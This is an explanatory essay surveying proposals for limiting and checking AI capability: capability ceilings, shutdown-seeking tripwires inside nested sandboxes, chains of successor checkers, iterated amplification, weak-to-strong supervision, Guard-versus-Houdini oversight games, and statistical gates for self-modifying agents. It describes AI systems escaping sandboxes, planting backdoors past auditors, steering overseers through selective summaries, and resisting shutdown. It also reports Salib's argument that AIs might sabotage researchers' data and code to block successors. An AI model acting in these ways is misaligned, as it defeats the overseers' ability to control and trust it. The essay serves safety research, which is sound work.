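A single score would not work here. Suppose testers score systems out of 100 on chemistry, persuasion and computer intrusion, and a system becomes dangerous when its persuasion and intrusion scores both exceed 50. A laboratory assistant that scores 95, 30 and 20 is harmless but averages 48, while a system that scores 5, 60 and 60 is dangerous but averages 42. A ceiling of 45 on the average would reject the assistant and accept the dangerous system.

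Separate ceilings would solve that problem if testers knew which combinations to forbid. With 20 capabilities there are 190 pairs and more than a million possible combinations, even before setting a threshold for each score. The ceilings are also useful only if a system can be strong in some capabilities while weak in others. Mateusz's example of a system already in the zone is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and does little else. He also cites the uneven language models of early 2025, including one that could answer doctoral-level questions but could not play tic-tac-toe well. Those models are weak evidence for a lasting ceiling, and Mateusz says it isn't clear how long such gaps will last.

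People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests a common core of intelligence. But someone with dyslexia or dyscalculia can have serious trouble with reading or arithmetic but normal ability elsewhere. Mateusz asks whether AI systems could be designed with similar gaps.

Software engineering looks like a hard case. Under the post's proposal, a coding agent must be good at writing software but unable to introduce vulnerabilities deliberately. A programmer who knows how to avoid a flaw generally knows how to create one, so the zone may well be empty here if it is defined by what the agent can do. Mateusz calls a domain "high-risk" when the useful and harmful capabilities are this hard to separate, and thinks such domains are common. The proposal does not cover automating AI safety research as a whole, because people understand that field too poorly to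 set the bounds.

Developers can also set bounds on the complete system, including its tools, filters and human supervision. A coding agent that cannot publish anything without review can do less damage than the same model on its own. But new tools can lift a model above the ceiling, so testers have to repeat the test whenever the system around the model changes. The post lists the size, shape and stability of the zone as open questions, along with how to measure it.

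### A tripwire that the system wants to reach

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer proposes a different way to find the ceiling, in which the AI's own behavior shows when it has reached it. The AI would have the primary goal of being shut down and a secondary goal of being helpful if it cannot manage that. It would run inside two nested sandboxes with an off switch between them. The developers would make the outer sandbox as strong as they can and the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough for the AI to escape the inner sandbox and reach the switch.

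For example, designers worried about manipulation can set puzzles about what people think and feel that are easier than actually manipulating anyone. A correct answer opens the inner sandbox. An AI too weak to solve the puzzles continues its work, while a stronger one solves them, presses the switch and stops. An AI has a reason to avoid an ordinary tripwire if shutdown would interfere with its goals, but this design motivates it to trigger the tripwire. The design therefore combines capability control with motivation selection.

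Two earlier papers contain similar ideas. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Martin, Everitt and Hutter studied an idealised learning agent and treated death as a state with zero reward. The agent avoids death if its ordinary rewards run from 1 to 10, because every other outcome is better, but seeks it if they run from −10 to −1. They suggested that this could lead to a tripwire whose condition nobody has to specify. In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), Goldstein and Robinson proposed systems whose only final goal is to be shut down, partly because this would create tripwires for dangerous capabilities.

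Conitzer also sets out what would have to be true for the design to work. He describes each AI by a list of scores, one per capability. Take just two, hacking and persuasion, and suppose that a system at (8, 6) would be dangerous. The developers will never build it if four conditions hold:

1. Some lower level, say (5, 3), is enough to leave the inner sandbox, and so is everything above it.
2. Before building anything stronger, the developers build and fully evaluate a system in between, say at (6, 5).
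3. That system leaves the inner sandbox at once and presses the switch.
4. The developers then stop building stronger systems.

This needs no common scale for hacking and persuasion because it only compares two systems when one is higher on both. But the conditions must hold for every dangerous combination. If (9, 2) is also dangerous, a system with lower scores on both must be able to escape the inner sandbox. A system at (5, 3) does not meet this condition because its persuasion score is higher than 2. Developers must anticipate every danger, and capability must not jump past the systems that would have given the warning.

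The third condition, which concerns the system's objective, is very demanding. Shutdown must actually be the AI's strongest goal, and the AI must pursue it quickly without causing other changes in the world. Conitzer notes that a goal in a language model's prompt is only one influence on its output. If earlier training has taught the model to complete every task, it might put off the shutdown until it has finished its work. Training might also produce a system that seems to pursue shutdown in evaluations but does something else outside them. The design is supposed to be a failsafe in case other safety work fails, but it still depends on training to instill this goal correctly.

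An AI that leaves the switch unpressed may therefore be too weak to reach it, or it may be able to reach it but not want to press it. Developers could check by sometimes giving the AI the answer to a puzzle and seeing whether it then presses the switch. The result would be evidence about the AI's goal at its present level of ability, but developers would still have to assume that a more capable successor keeps the same goal.

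The design may also solve a narrower problem than its supporters think. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing arguments for expecting AI systems to resist shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. If resistance is rare, an ordinary off switch will provide much of the same protection. But an ordinary switch works only if people notice when to use it, and Conitzer's design would not depend on that.

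After a shutdown, the scheme would depend on people. If they have come to rely on the AI, a sudden shutdown could do harm, so Conitzer prefers puzzles that a system solves immediately or not at all. Developers will also be tempted to restart the AI with harder puzzles. He thinks this could be reasonable if they first study what happened and learn something that makes them comfortable proceeding. If they only strengthen the inner sandbox each time until the AI goes back to work, they are raising the capability ceiling to match the system's abilities.

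## Chains in which each system checks a stronger successor

Developers want a capability ceiling partly because people get worse at checking AI systems as those systems become more capable. Some researchers have instead tried to extend the checking with a chain in which a system that people already trust would judge a slightly stronger one, which would then judge the next.

### Armstrong's chain

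Stuart Armstrong proposed such a chain in a 2007 manuscript and summarised it for a mailing list in *Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008). He argued that people cannot tell whether a far more capable machine deserves trust, but they can understand one that is only a little more capable than they are. That machine can understand and vouch for a slightly better one, and so on up to a superintelligence.

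The top system works out what would follow from adopting a particular set of moral rules, and people decide whether they could accept the result. Armstrong thought this suited human abilities, since we are hopeless at predicting such consequences but good at judging them once we see them. He wanted a very good future that did not kill anybody, rather than the best possible one. In a seminar abstract, he described the approach as replacing the hard problem of friendliness with "the somewhat easier problem of trust".

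The Alignment Forum post *AGI Chaining* lists what to do when a link fails. If any system reports that it or another is untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start over. They also start over if the chain passes its checks but behaves badly. If the chain refuses to shut down and can enforce the refusal, they can only negotiate. If a link breaks without anyone noticing, they are "probably doomed".

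Suppose the fourth system in a chain of six approves the fifth by mistake. The first three can keep checking the fourth and find nothing wrong, because its error was unintentional. But all the information people get about the sixth now comes through the fifth, which nobody has judged correctly.

As a precaution, Armstrong proposes making each system only slightly more capable than its creator, so that the creator can still understand it. This makes development slow, and every restart has to begin with a system simple enough for people to understand.

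### Iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid having a weaker system judge a stronger one. A person and many copies of the trusted system would work as a group to train its successor. The group should be more capable than the successor, even if no single member is.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, developed this "iterated amplification" for tasks that nobody can do or judge alone, such as designing a city's transit system. Each round has two operations:

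1. *Amplify.* A person breaks a hard question into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the current model and combines the answers. To compare two transit designs, one copy might estimate the costs while another looks for neighbourhoods that each design would serve badly.
2. *Distil.* Developers train a new model to give the group's answer directly, without the slow process of consulting all the copies.

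The new model then replaces the old one and the next round begins. If *H* is the person and *A*ₙ is the model after round *n*, then

*A*ₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ)).

The group doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the next model can still learn from their answers. The Go program AlphaGo Zero improved similarly, by using its neural network to search through possible moves and then training the network to predict what the search would choose. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas iterated amplification has no outside score, and the standard is implicit in how the person combines the answers.

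Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of puzzle. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must predict where an item will be after many moves. To find its position after 32 moves, one copy of the model finds its position after 16, and another copy starts from there and finds its position after 16 more. The models learned nearly as fast as models trained on the correct answers. They needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of how to break up a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

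A hand-written program replaced the person in these experiments, so, as the researchers acknowledged, they do not show whether people can break real problems into smaller ones. The experiments also tested only whether accuracy lasts over many rounds, so they would not reveal a harmful aim in a model that solved the puzzles correctly.

### What has to survive each round

Ajeya Cotra's summary, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, lists the properties the scheme seems to need. Distillation and amplification must both robustly preserve alignment, meaning that the system acts in its user's interests. If the first model is aligned and neither operation ever breaks alignment, every later model is aligned too. Some people must also be able to keep amplifying their abilities without hitting a limit.

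The case for distillation is that narrow imitation gives a model little reason to develop aims of its own, and that its more capable teacher should be able to spot its mistakes. But Christiano and colleagues pointed out that the trained model may solve a task in a completely different way from the group. This is useful because breaking up a problem is often inefficient, though it also means that people can read the group's steps but not the model's.

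*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which the amplified group also oversees the model directly whenever the model's training target changes. This brings the scheme closer to a gate. In the basic version, the group's judgement shapes the successor, but the successor never has to pass a separate test.

The case for amplification is that each copy does a small task of a kind it already does well, under a person's direction. Armstrong doubted this in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, where he argued that a system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, may be safe until it can influence which messages people send. Developers can probably show that a new model is safe when it has the same tasks and options as the old one, but that result does not cover the harder tasks and additional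 options they want to give it.

Armstrong also worried that the copies could steer the decisions of the person in the middle. As the work gets more complex, the person relies on copies to summarise information and predict the results of each choice. The copies could influence a decision by what they mention, without lying. They would not have to cooperate, since a shared bias would have the same effect. If the person asks several copies for a plan and takes the first acceptable one, distillation will favour whatever wins approval fastest. Armstrong thought a few rounds of this could produce expert manipulators.

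A commenter on his post replied that Christiano wanted to preserve something less demanding than a full set of human values: "corrigibility", a disposition to help the user and keep the user in control. A model that is imperfectly corrigible might still accept correction, while a model with slightly wrong values may resist it. The commenter conceded that this advantage might not be real. I find no experiment in the toy puzzles that gives evidence for or against it.

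Yudkowsky made a broader complaint in a critique that MIRI published: Christiano's answer to one difficulty tended to make another worse, and Yudkowsky could not see any single concrete setup in which the whole scheme worked. Christiano treated the matter as open and, in *Prize for probable problems*, offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed.

### Three rounds with a personal assistant

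Cotra's example is a personal assistant. The version below adds some details to show what the checker can and cannot see.

| Round | Who checks | What they check | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person | Whether *A*₀ writes emails and schedules meetings as she would | How *A*₀ handles requests she has not tried |
| 2 | The person with 20 copies of *A*₀ | Whether *A*₁ plans a client's week as the group would | Faults that all the copies share, and how *A*₁ reaches its plan |
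| 3 | The person with 20 copies of *A*₁ | Whether *A*₂ runs the client's business as the group would | Most of the original documents, which she knows only from summaries |

Suppose *A*₀ leaves out bad news in 1 email out of 100. If the person reads 50 of its emails, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of them shows the fault, in which case she approves the model.

In round 2, the copies check one another's summaries. But a copy that does not think a piece of bad news is worth mentioning is unlikely to object when another copy omits it. The group's plan for the week leaves out an overdue tax payment, and *A*₁ learns to treat such a plan as good. In round 3, copies of *A*₁ summarise a contract without its penalty clause, and the person approves the summary. *A*₂ may match the group perfectly and still be unsafe, because the group itself is wrong.

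The person could read some of the original documents, chosen at random. This is easy in round 1, when they are emails, but by round 3 she might need a week to understand one. Careful checking is therefore most valuable in the early rounds.

### Learning from a weaker supervisor

OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested a more direct form of weak supervision, with a small model standing in for people and a larger model for a system more capable than people. According to *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), researchers first train the small model on correct answers, then train the large "student" on the small model's answers, including its mistakes. They also train another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well the student could have done.

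They measure success by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the comparison model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the comparison model.

A student can also copy its teacher's errors. The OpenAI team reduced this problem by adding a term to the training objective that made the student more confident in its own predictions, which improved results on most of the datasets. A later theoretical analysis, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), found that the weak teacher and the training objective are the main limits. The teacher has to be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Too much training on the teacher's answers makes the student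 worse.

This is encouraging for getting good work out of a strong model, but it is much weaker evidence about safety. A student that favors its own answers over its supervisor's does better when the supervisor is wrong about the facts, but this becomes a problem if they disagree because the student has a different aim. PGR would not help in that case, because calculating it requires the correct answers, and weak supervisors are used because nobody has those answers.

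### Oversight as a game

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied supervisors whose opponents were trying to beat them. One language model played the "Guard", or overseer, and another played "Houdini", whose aim was to defeat the oversight. The researchers rated each model separately in the two roles on the Elo scale used in chess. If the Guard's rating is *G* and Houdini's is *H*, the Guard's chance of winning is

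*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

With equal ratings, each side has a 50% chance of winning, while a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general capability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. They expected a model to need some minimum capability to play a game at all, then to improve steadily as its capability rose, until further capability no longer helped. A simple counting game showed this pattern. They then ran four games closer to real oversight.

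| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the one hidden killer among them | Both sides improve, villagers faster |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Judges improve on most question sets, debaters stay about level |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor spots a hidden flaw in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster |
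| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | Monitors improve, escaping AIs stay about level |

The debate result is the most hopeful, because a better judge gained an advantage that better debaters did not cancel out. The code result looks worse because more capable attackers were more likely to write a flaw that worked, though they were no better at hiding their flaws.

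All four games leave out a lot. The code flaws only had to get past automated tests and an AI auditor, and many would have been obvious to a person. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas two capable systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. In Wargames, a third model narrated the story and decided who won, so a model could win with an escape plan it could never carry out. The models also dated from early 2025 or before, and the trends may not continue in much more capable ones.

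The researchers also told every model which side it was on. In a real chain, the overseer would not know whether its successor was hostile, and people could not be certain about the overseer. Nobody could look up the right answer afterwards. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith says the difficulty of evaluating alignment research may be a barrier to handing it over to AI. A judgment about whether a successor's aims are safe seems to me at least as hard to evaluate.

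### How small the gap must be

All these chains assume that developers can keep the capability gap between neighbouring systems small enough for each system to judge the next reliably. Engels and colleagues expressed this assumption mathematically as a series of games in which each approved system becomes the next overseer. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins every game.

In one of their examples, the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general capability and has a 300-point advantage in the game. Skill rises point for point with general capability on both sides. Their formula gives these results:

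| Number of steps | Overseer's position in each game | Chance of winning each game | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 points behind | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 50 points behind | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | 33 points ahead | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | 75 points ahead | 61% | 14% |

Smaller steps make each game easier for the overseer, but they also add more games it could lose. Two steps are best here, and even then the chain usually fails. If the steps were so small that neighbours were almost identical, the overseer would be 200 points ahead and still lose about a quarter of its games. A small gap is not enough; for the overseer to have a 99% chance of winning a game, the game must also favour it by about 800 points when both sides are equally capable.

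Engels and colleagues estimated that with a gap of 400 points between the first overseer and the final system, oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates are lower for larger gaps. The researchers calculated these estimates by applying the theory to trends fitted to the games, without training a chain of successors. The estimates deserve some caution because, in the actual Backdoor Code games, even the strongest attackers did not win much more than half the time against the weakest auditors, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% success rate for oversight.

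Wargames shows why smaller steps may not help. If weaker AIs are about as good at escaping as stronger ones, using a weaker one in the first game does not make that game much easier.

Developers may not be able to choose how much more capable each successor is than the system checking it. A training run can produce a larger jump than they planned, which they can discover only by testing the new model. If they notice the jump, they could discard the model and train a weaker one. But the gap that matters is in the skill of deceiving the overseer, which general benchmarks may not measure.

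### A checker that refuses to build its successor

An AI that knows it cannot judge its successor might decline to build one. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that capable systems will have good reason to decline. He applies the usual arguments for fearing a more capable AI to the AI that would create it. A successor with different goals could compete with its creator for resources or destroy it. Salib claims that a system pursuing goals would act as if it were afraid, not that it would literally feel fear.

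Salib argues that an AI may not solve the problem by copying its own objective into the successor, because training often instils a different goal from the one it rewards. In one experiment, an AI earned rewards for opening chests, each of which needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When researchers put the AI in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

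An AI that developers reward for making paper clips might come to value bending metal instead. If it trained a successor with the same reward, the successor might discover that casting paper clips is faster and come to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, so it would be an improvement by the original objective, but it would not value the bending that its creator cares about. To pass on its real goal, the first AI would have to find that goal among its billions of parameters, and Salib sees no reason why this should be much easier for an AI than for people.

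Much then depends on which abilities come first. Salib expects AI systems to become able to recognise the danger of a misaligned successor first, then to build better AI, and only later to align it. He reasons that each later ability seems to require the previous one and something more. If he is right, and if the AI systems could decide, capability would level off at about the human level until somebody solved alignment.

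One objection is that an AI can become more capable without building anything that might have new goals. It could get faster chips, use better tools, or make copies of itself and delete them after each task. Salib replies that copies with a goal such as "maximize the metal that I bend" would become rivals, and that a very large increase in speed could change an AI's priorities. Neither reply rules out a long series of modest improvements. An AI could also change itself gradually and keep a backup, although a version whose goals had shifted would have no reason to restore it.

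Experience since 2024 also raises doubts about Salib's argument. He reported that GPT-4 could already explain why an AI should worry about a more powerful AI, yet two years later Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged. This does not refute Salib, because his argument does not cover systems that lack a model of their own goals. But being able to explain the danger clearly does not make a model refuse to help build more powerful AI.

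Even if Salib is right, the refusal would protect the AI's goals, not those of the people relying on it. A checker with bad goals might reject a successor that people would want. If it later learned how to align successors with itself, it could approve one that shared its bad goals. Salib suggests that AI systems might corrupt researchers' data and add bugs to their code to stop them from building a more powerful AI, and he thinks this sabotage could save humanity from a mistake. But developers using such a system as a checker would see successors repeatedly fail without knowing whether the successors were unsafe or the checker had sabotaged them.

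## Statistical tests that decide which self-improvements to keep

A developer can run an AI system and its proposed successor on the same tasks and compare their scores, instead of trusting one system's judgement of the next. Researchers designed several gates of this kind in 2025 and 2026. Most suit language-model agents that rewrite their own harness (the prompts, memory, tools and workflow rules around the model) while the model's parameters stay fixed. In each round, a proposer, usually another language model, suggests a change, and the gate chooses between the changed agent and the current one, called the incumbent.

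The simplest gate, called greedy, accepts any change that scores higher than the current agent on a set of validation tasks. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a case in which this gate accepted a harmful change. The agent wrote short programs, and in round 17 the proposer suggested that it check each program against the first example in the problem before finishing. On 40 validation problems, the change raised the score on four, lowered it on two and made no difference to the other 34. The average rose from 60.5% to 64.5%, so the gate accepted the change. On 300 held-out problems, however, the average fell from 75.1% to 67.0%. One of these problems asked how many days off a Martian year could contain. The changed agent's program was right for the first example, a year of exactly two weeks, but wrong for the second, a year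 of two days.

Many such changes pass by luck. Suppose a change affects 6 of 40 tasks and is equally likely to help or hurt each one. It helps more tasks than it hurts about 34% of the time, so a greedy gate will keep about ten of every 30 worthless changes. A change that is 60% likely to hurt each task it affects still passes about 18% of the time.

Reusing the validation tasks makes this worse, because the proposer learns to fit them. Gao and colleagues ran a stress test that used the same 20 questions to propose and validate changes. After ten rounds, the agent scored 2.2 points lower on new questions than when it started, although its validation score had kept rising. In one case, the agent saved a note with the answer to a question about a Lady Gaga remix album. It then answered that question correctly, but it also retrieved the note for other questions containing the word "album", which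 led it to read fewer source paragraphs for them.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the Gödel machine's proof of improvement with a statistical test. The procedure works with any method of proposing changes and has two stages. Screening runs a few tests that take little compute to find promising changes. Confirmation then tests the chosen change on new data, because the change that scores highest in screening, like GOLEM's best-looking candidate, probably owes part of its score to luck. The developers must settle on the candidate, the test and the permitted chance of error before they draw the confirmation data.

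In the simplest version, both agents attempt the same *n* tasks, and the gate calculates a cautious estimate of the true gain:

lower bound = average gain − (*b* − *a*) · √(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*)

Here *a* and *b* are the smallest and largest possible differences on one task, and *α* is the permitted chance of accepting a change that brings no real gain. The gate accepts a change only if the lower bound is above zero. If each task is scored 0 or 1, the difference ranges from −1 to 1, so *b* − *a* is 2. With *α* at 5%, an average gain of 5 percentage points over 1,000 tasks gives a lower bound of about −2.7 points, so the gate rejects the change. With the same average gain over 4,000 tasks, the lower bound is about +1.1 points, and the gate accepts the change.

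A 5% chance of error per test is too high for a system that keeps modifying itself. If it tested 40 changes that don't help, the chance of accepting at least one would be 87%. Wu and colleagues therefore set an error budget *δ* for the system's whole life and divide it among the attempts. One schedule gives the *k*th attempt an error probability of *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)). With a budget of 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the next 0.83% and the next 0.42%, and the total never exceeds 5%, however many attempts there are. The chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't help is at most 5%. This holds even if the proposer learns from earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before it.

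The budget also makes real improvements harder to accept. Wu and colleagues consider a change that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, with at most 512 comparisons per attempt. A test at the 5% level accepts it 29% of the time. By the tenth attempt, the permitted error has fallen to 0.045%, and their test accepts the same change less than 5% of the time. The best possible test would accept it only 15% of the time. They also prove that if the evidence available at each attempt stays limited in a certain sense, a gate with a budget like this will accept only finitely many changes. A developer who restarts the budget to escape this limit gives up the original guarantee.

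Their simulations suggest that, in practice, most of the protection against bad changes comes from the separate confirmation stage. In one task, choosing settings for calculating 36 integrals, a system that adopted changes after screening alone made at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. The Statistical Gödel Machine made none, though it needed about nine times as many evaluations. But a gate that confirmed each change at the 5% level, with no lifetime budget, also made no errors and needed fewer evaluations than the Statistical Gödel Machine. In another set of simulations, the budget cut the share of runs with an error from about 4% to 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect, and the system ended with a lower score because it had missed useful changes. The budget gives a guarantee for long runs that confirmation alone cannot, but these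 experiments do not show that it produces a better system.

The evidence from real training is thin, consisting of one run with two decisions. In a 2026 revision, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and used the gate to decide whether to adopt versions trained further at lower learning rates. Over 25,000 confirmation comparisons, the first candidate was right and the incumbent wrong 3,941 times, while the reverse happened 954 times, so the gate accepted the candidate. The next candidate scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent in screening, but in confirmation it won 401 comparisons and lost 405, so the gate kept the incumbent.

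The revision also withdrew some earlier claims. The 2025 version reported a certified gain of 5.5 points on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark, but a matched comparison gives 1.5. Wu and colleagues no longer count their results on CIFAR-10 and a simulated lunar lander as certified, because the lower bounds in their own graphs were below zero. A gate's guarantee depends on reliable records of what it tested and against which baseline.

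### TRUST: evidence as winnings

Gao and colleagues designed TRUST (Trustworthy Recursive Updates with Statistical Testing) to accept more of the good changes. It relaxes the standard by allowing small losses and by limiting the share of accepted changes that are bad, rather than the chance of ever accepting a bad one.

For each change, the null hypothesis is that the change lowers the agent's true average score by at least a margin *ε*, which was 10 points in the main experiment. The gate accepts the change if the evidence is strong enough to reject this hypothesis.

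TRUST measures that evidence with an *e-value*, which works like a gambler's total. The gambler starts with 1 unit and bets, task by task, that the change does not lose 10 points. If the null hypothesis is true, the odds give the gambler no gain on average, so the chance of ever turning 1 unit into 100 is at most 1%. A higher chance would push the average above 1. A total of 100 is therefore good evidence that the null hypothesis is false. Unlike many ordinary tests, this one allows the gambler to check the total after every task and stop as soon as it is high enough.

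Let *D* be the changed agent's score on a task minus the incumbent's, and let *Y* = (1 + *D*)/2, which is 1 for a complete win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a complete loss. A true loss of 10 points corresponds to an average *Y* of 0.45. After each task, TRUST multiplies the evidence by

1 + *η*(*Y* − 0.45)/0.45

where *η* is the fraction of the winnings at stake. If *η* is 0.5, a win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.056 and a loss by 0.5. Now suppose a change makes the agent fail one task in ten that it used to pass, and has no other effect. The average multiplier is 0.9 × 1.056 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, so the evidence does not grow on average. A tie counts slightly in the change's favour because a change that loses 10 points should produce fewer ties and more losses.

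### Three rounds of TRUST

Gao and colleagues ran 30 rounds with a total budget *q* of 0.30. By default, TRUST divides the remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds, which gives 0.01 per round. It multiplies this share by the number of changes accepted so far plus one to get the permitted error *α*, and accepts a change when the evidence reaches 1/*α*.

The results below are invented. For simplicity, the calculation uses a single betting fraction of 0.5 (TRUST averages over four) and omits TRUST's correction for reused tasks.

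| Round | Budget left | Accepted so far | *α* | Evidence needed | Wins / losses / ties | Evidence after 40 tasks | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 10 / 2 / 28 | 134 | Accept |
| 2 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 4 / 2 / 34 | 11 | Reject |
| 3 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.02 | 50 | 5 / 0 / 35 | 72 | Accept |

A greedy gate would accept all three changes. The change in round 2 has the same pattern of wins and losses as the programming change that failed on new problems, and its evidence falls far short of what TRUST requires. The change in round 3 passes only because TRUST has already accepted another change. In round 1, it would have needed evidence of 100.

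TRUST lowers the threshold after each acceptance because it controls the *false evolution rate*, which Gao and colleagues define as the expected share of accepted changes that lose at least *ε*. If the gate has already accepted nine changes, a bad tenth change makes up at most 10% of the total. TRUST can therefore allow ten times the chance of error and deduct the same 0.01 from the budget. Since the deductions never total more than *q*, the false evolution rate never exceeds *q*.

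This rate differs from the false acceptance rate, the share of bad changes that a gate accepts. Suppose a proposer offers 90 bad changes and 10 good ones, and the gate accepts one of each. The false acceptance rate is about 1%, but half of the accepted changes are bad. A poor proposer can therefore make a strict gate look worse on TRUST's measure.

A language model can adjust how much of the budget TRUST spends in each round. Before validation begins, it reads the proposed change and the history, and assigns more of the budget to promising candidates. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, because it can only reallocate the budget. In one run, a proposal left in place an instruction to answer every question with the first title shown. The model flagged this and recommended a very strict threshold. TRUST rejected the change and later accepted a better one.

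The guarantee holds only if the true bias from reusing tasks is no larger than a parameter *β*. TRUST draws 40 tasks each round from the same pool of 200, so the proposer gradually learns about them. To compensate, *β* makes the test harder to pass in proportion to the chance of drawing a task that earlier rounds have used. Gao and colleagues have no method for finding the right value of *β* from data.

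### Results against the greedy gate

Gao and colleagues compared five gates on three benchmarks: HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles; DROP, which tests reasoning about the details of a passage; and APPS, a set of programming problems. They used two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, and ran each combination of gate, model and benchmark five times. The averages over the six combinations of model and benchmark are below. The PACE gate limits the chance of error within each round but not over the whole run.

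| Gate | Final gain (points) | Accepted changes that did not improve the agent | Improving changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 23.6 | 45.59% | 51% |
| PACE | 22.4 | 1.1% | 8% |
| Statistical Gödel Machine (Hoeffding test) | 2.8 | 0% | 0.6% |
| TRUST | 24.8 | 2.78% | 14% |

The drop from 45.59% to 2.78% is large, and the measure is stricter than TRUST's guarantee. The rates count every accepted change that failed to raise the score on 300 held-out tasks, while the guarantee covers only losses of 10 points or more. All of TRUST's errors came from two of its 30 runs. Its agents also kept their gains, with the largest fall from an earlier peak averaging 0.05 points, compared with 5 points under the greedy gate.

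In the table, PACE made fewer errors than TRUST, but TRUST accepted more of the real improvements and so finished 2.4 points higher. TRUST's final gain was only about a point larger than the greedy gate's, and the greedy gate finished ahead in two of the six combinations.

The Statistical Gödel Machine accepted almost no changes because the experiment gave it too little data. With 40 tasks and the settings Gao and colleagues chose, a change needs an average gain of about 32 points to pass the lower-bound formula in the first round, and about 47 by the tenth. Wu and colleagues used 25,000 comparisons per decision in their own training run.

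Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to other agents. The researchers had built faults into the starting agent, such as the instruction to use the first title as the answer, which made large, easily detected improvements possible. The results also depend heavily on the margin, *ε*. On HotpotQA with the DeepSeek model, TRUST accepted no changes when *ε* was 0. When *ε* was 15 points, 58% of the changes it accepted were not improvements.

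### SAHOO: measuring drift as well as quality

Both of these gates look only at task scores. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, added checks for other kinds of change. They had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, revise its work on each task for up to 20 cycles, and monitored it in three ways:

- A *Goal Drift Index* combines changes in meaning (with a weight of 0.38), in the statistical distribution of outputs (0.29), in structure (0.21) and in vocabulary (0.12).
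- Constraint checks look for specific faults, such as invalid code or invented facts.
- A regression measure estimates the risk that a new cycle will undo earlier gains.

The process stops if the drift index passes a threshold, the regression risk gets too high, a cycle satisfies none of the constraints, or quality stops changing. Sahoo and colleagues learned the index's weights from human judgements of drift and set its threshold at 0.44, using 18 calibration tasks with three cycles each.

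They then ran 189 tasks, divided equally among code, mathematics and truthful question answering. Quality rose by 18.3% in code and 16.8% in mathematics, with no constraint violations. In truthful question answering it rose by only 3.8%, and the checks recorded 170 violations, more than half of them fabrications. The stopping rule applied only when a cycle satisfied no constraints, so a violation did not necessarily stop the process.

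Sahoo and colleagues also measured the ratio of quality to drift in each cycle. It began near 1, fell to between 0.6 and 0.7 by the second or third cycle, then levelled off. They conclude that early improvements reduce alignment only a little and later ones reduce it more, and they suggest stopping after five to seven cycles. If the pattern holds more widely, a gate should become stricter as improvements accumulate, whereas TRUST's threshold drops with each acceptance.

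The index is a doubtful measure of alignment, though. When a model replaces a wrong answer with a right one, it changes the answer's meaning, and probably its structure and vocabulary too, so improvement itself produces some drift. A model could also begin to insert a subtle security flaw while changing very little of its code. Only the human judgements connect the index to anything people care about, and 18 tasks is a small sample for learning that connection. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, but individual tasks varied widely and 68 of the 189 showed rising drift.

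The paper also gives conflicting values for the share of tasks that converged (27.5% and 91.5%) and for the number of calibration tasks (6 and 18). Its figures are best read as a first attempt at measuring drift.

### From task scores to harm

The Statistical Gödel Machine defines a safe change as one that improves a chosen score, while TRUST defines it as one that does not lower the score by 10 points or more. Suppose a new version of the office agent completes 80% of its tasks instead of 70%, but exceeds its permissions in 7 of every 1,000 tasks instead of 4. With enough data, either gate would accept the new version, because neither measures how often the agent exceeds its permissions.

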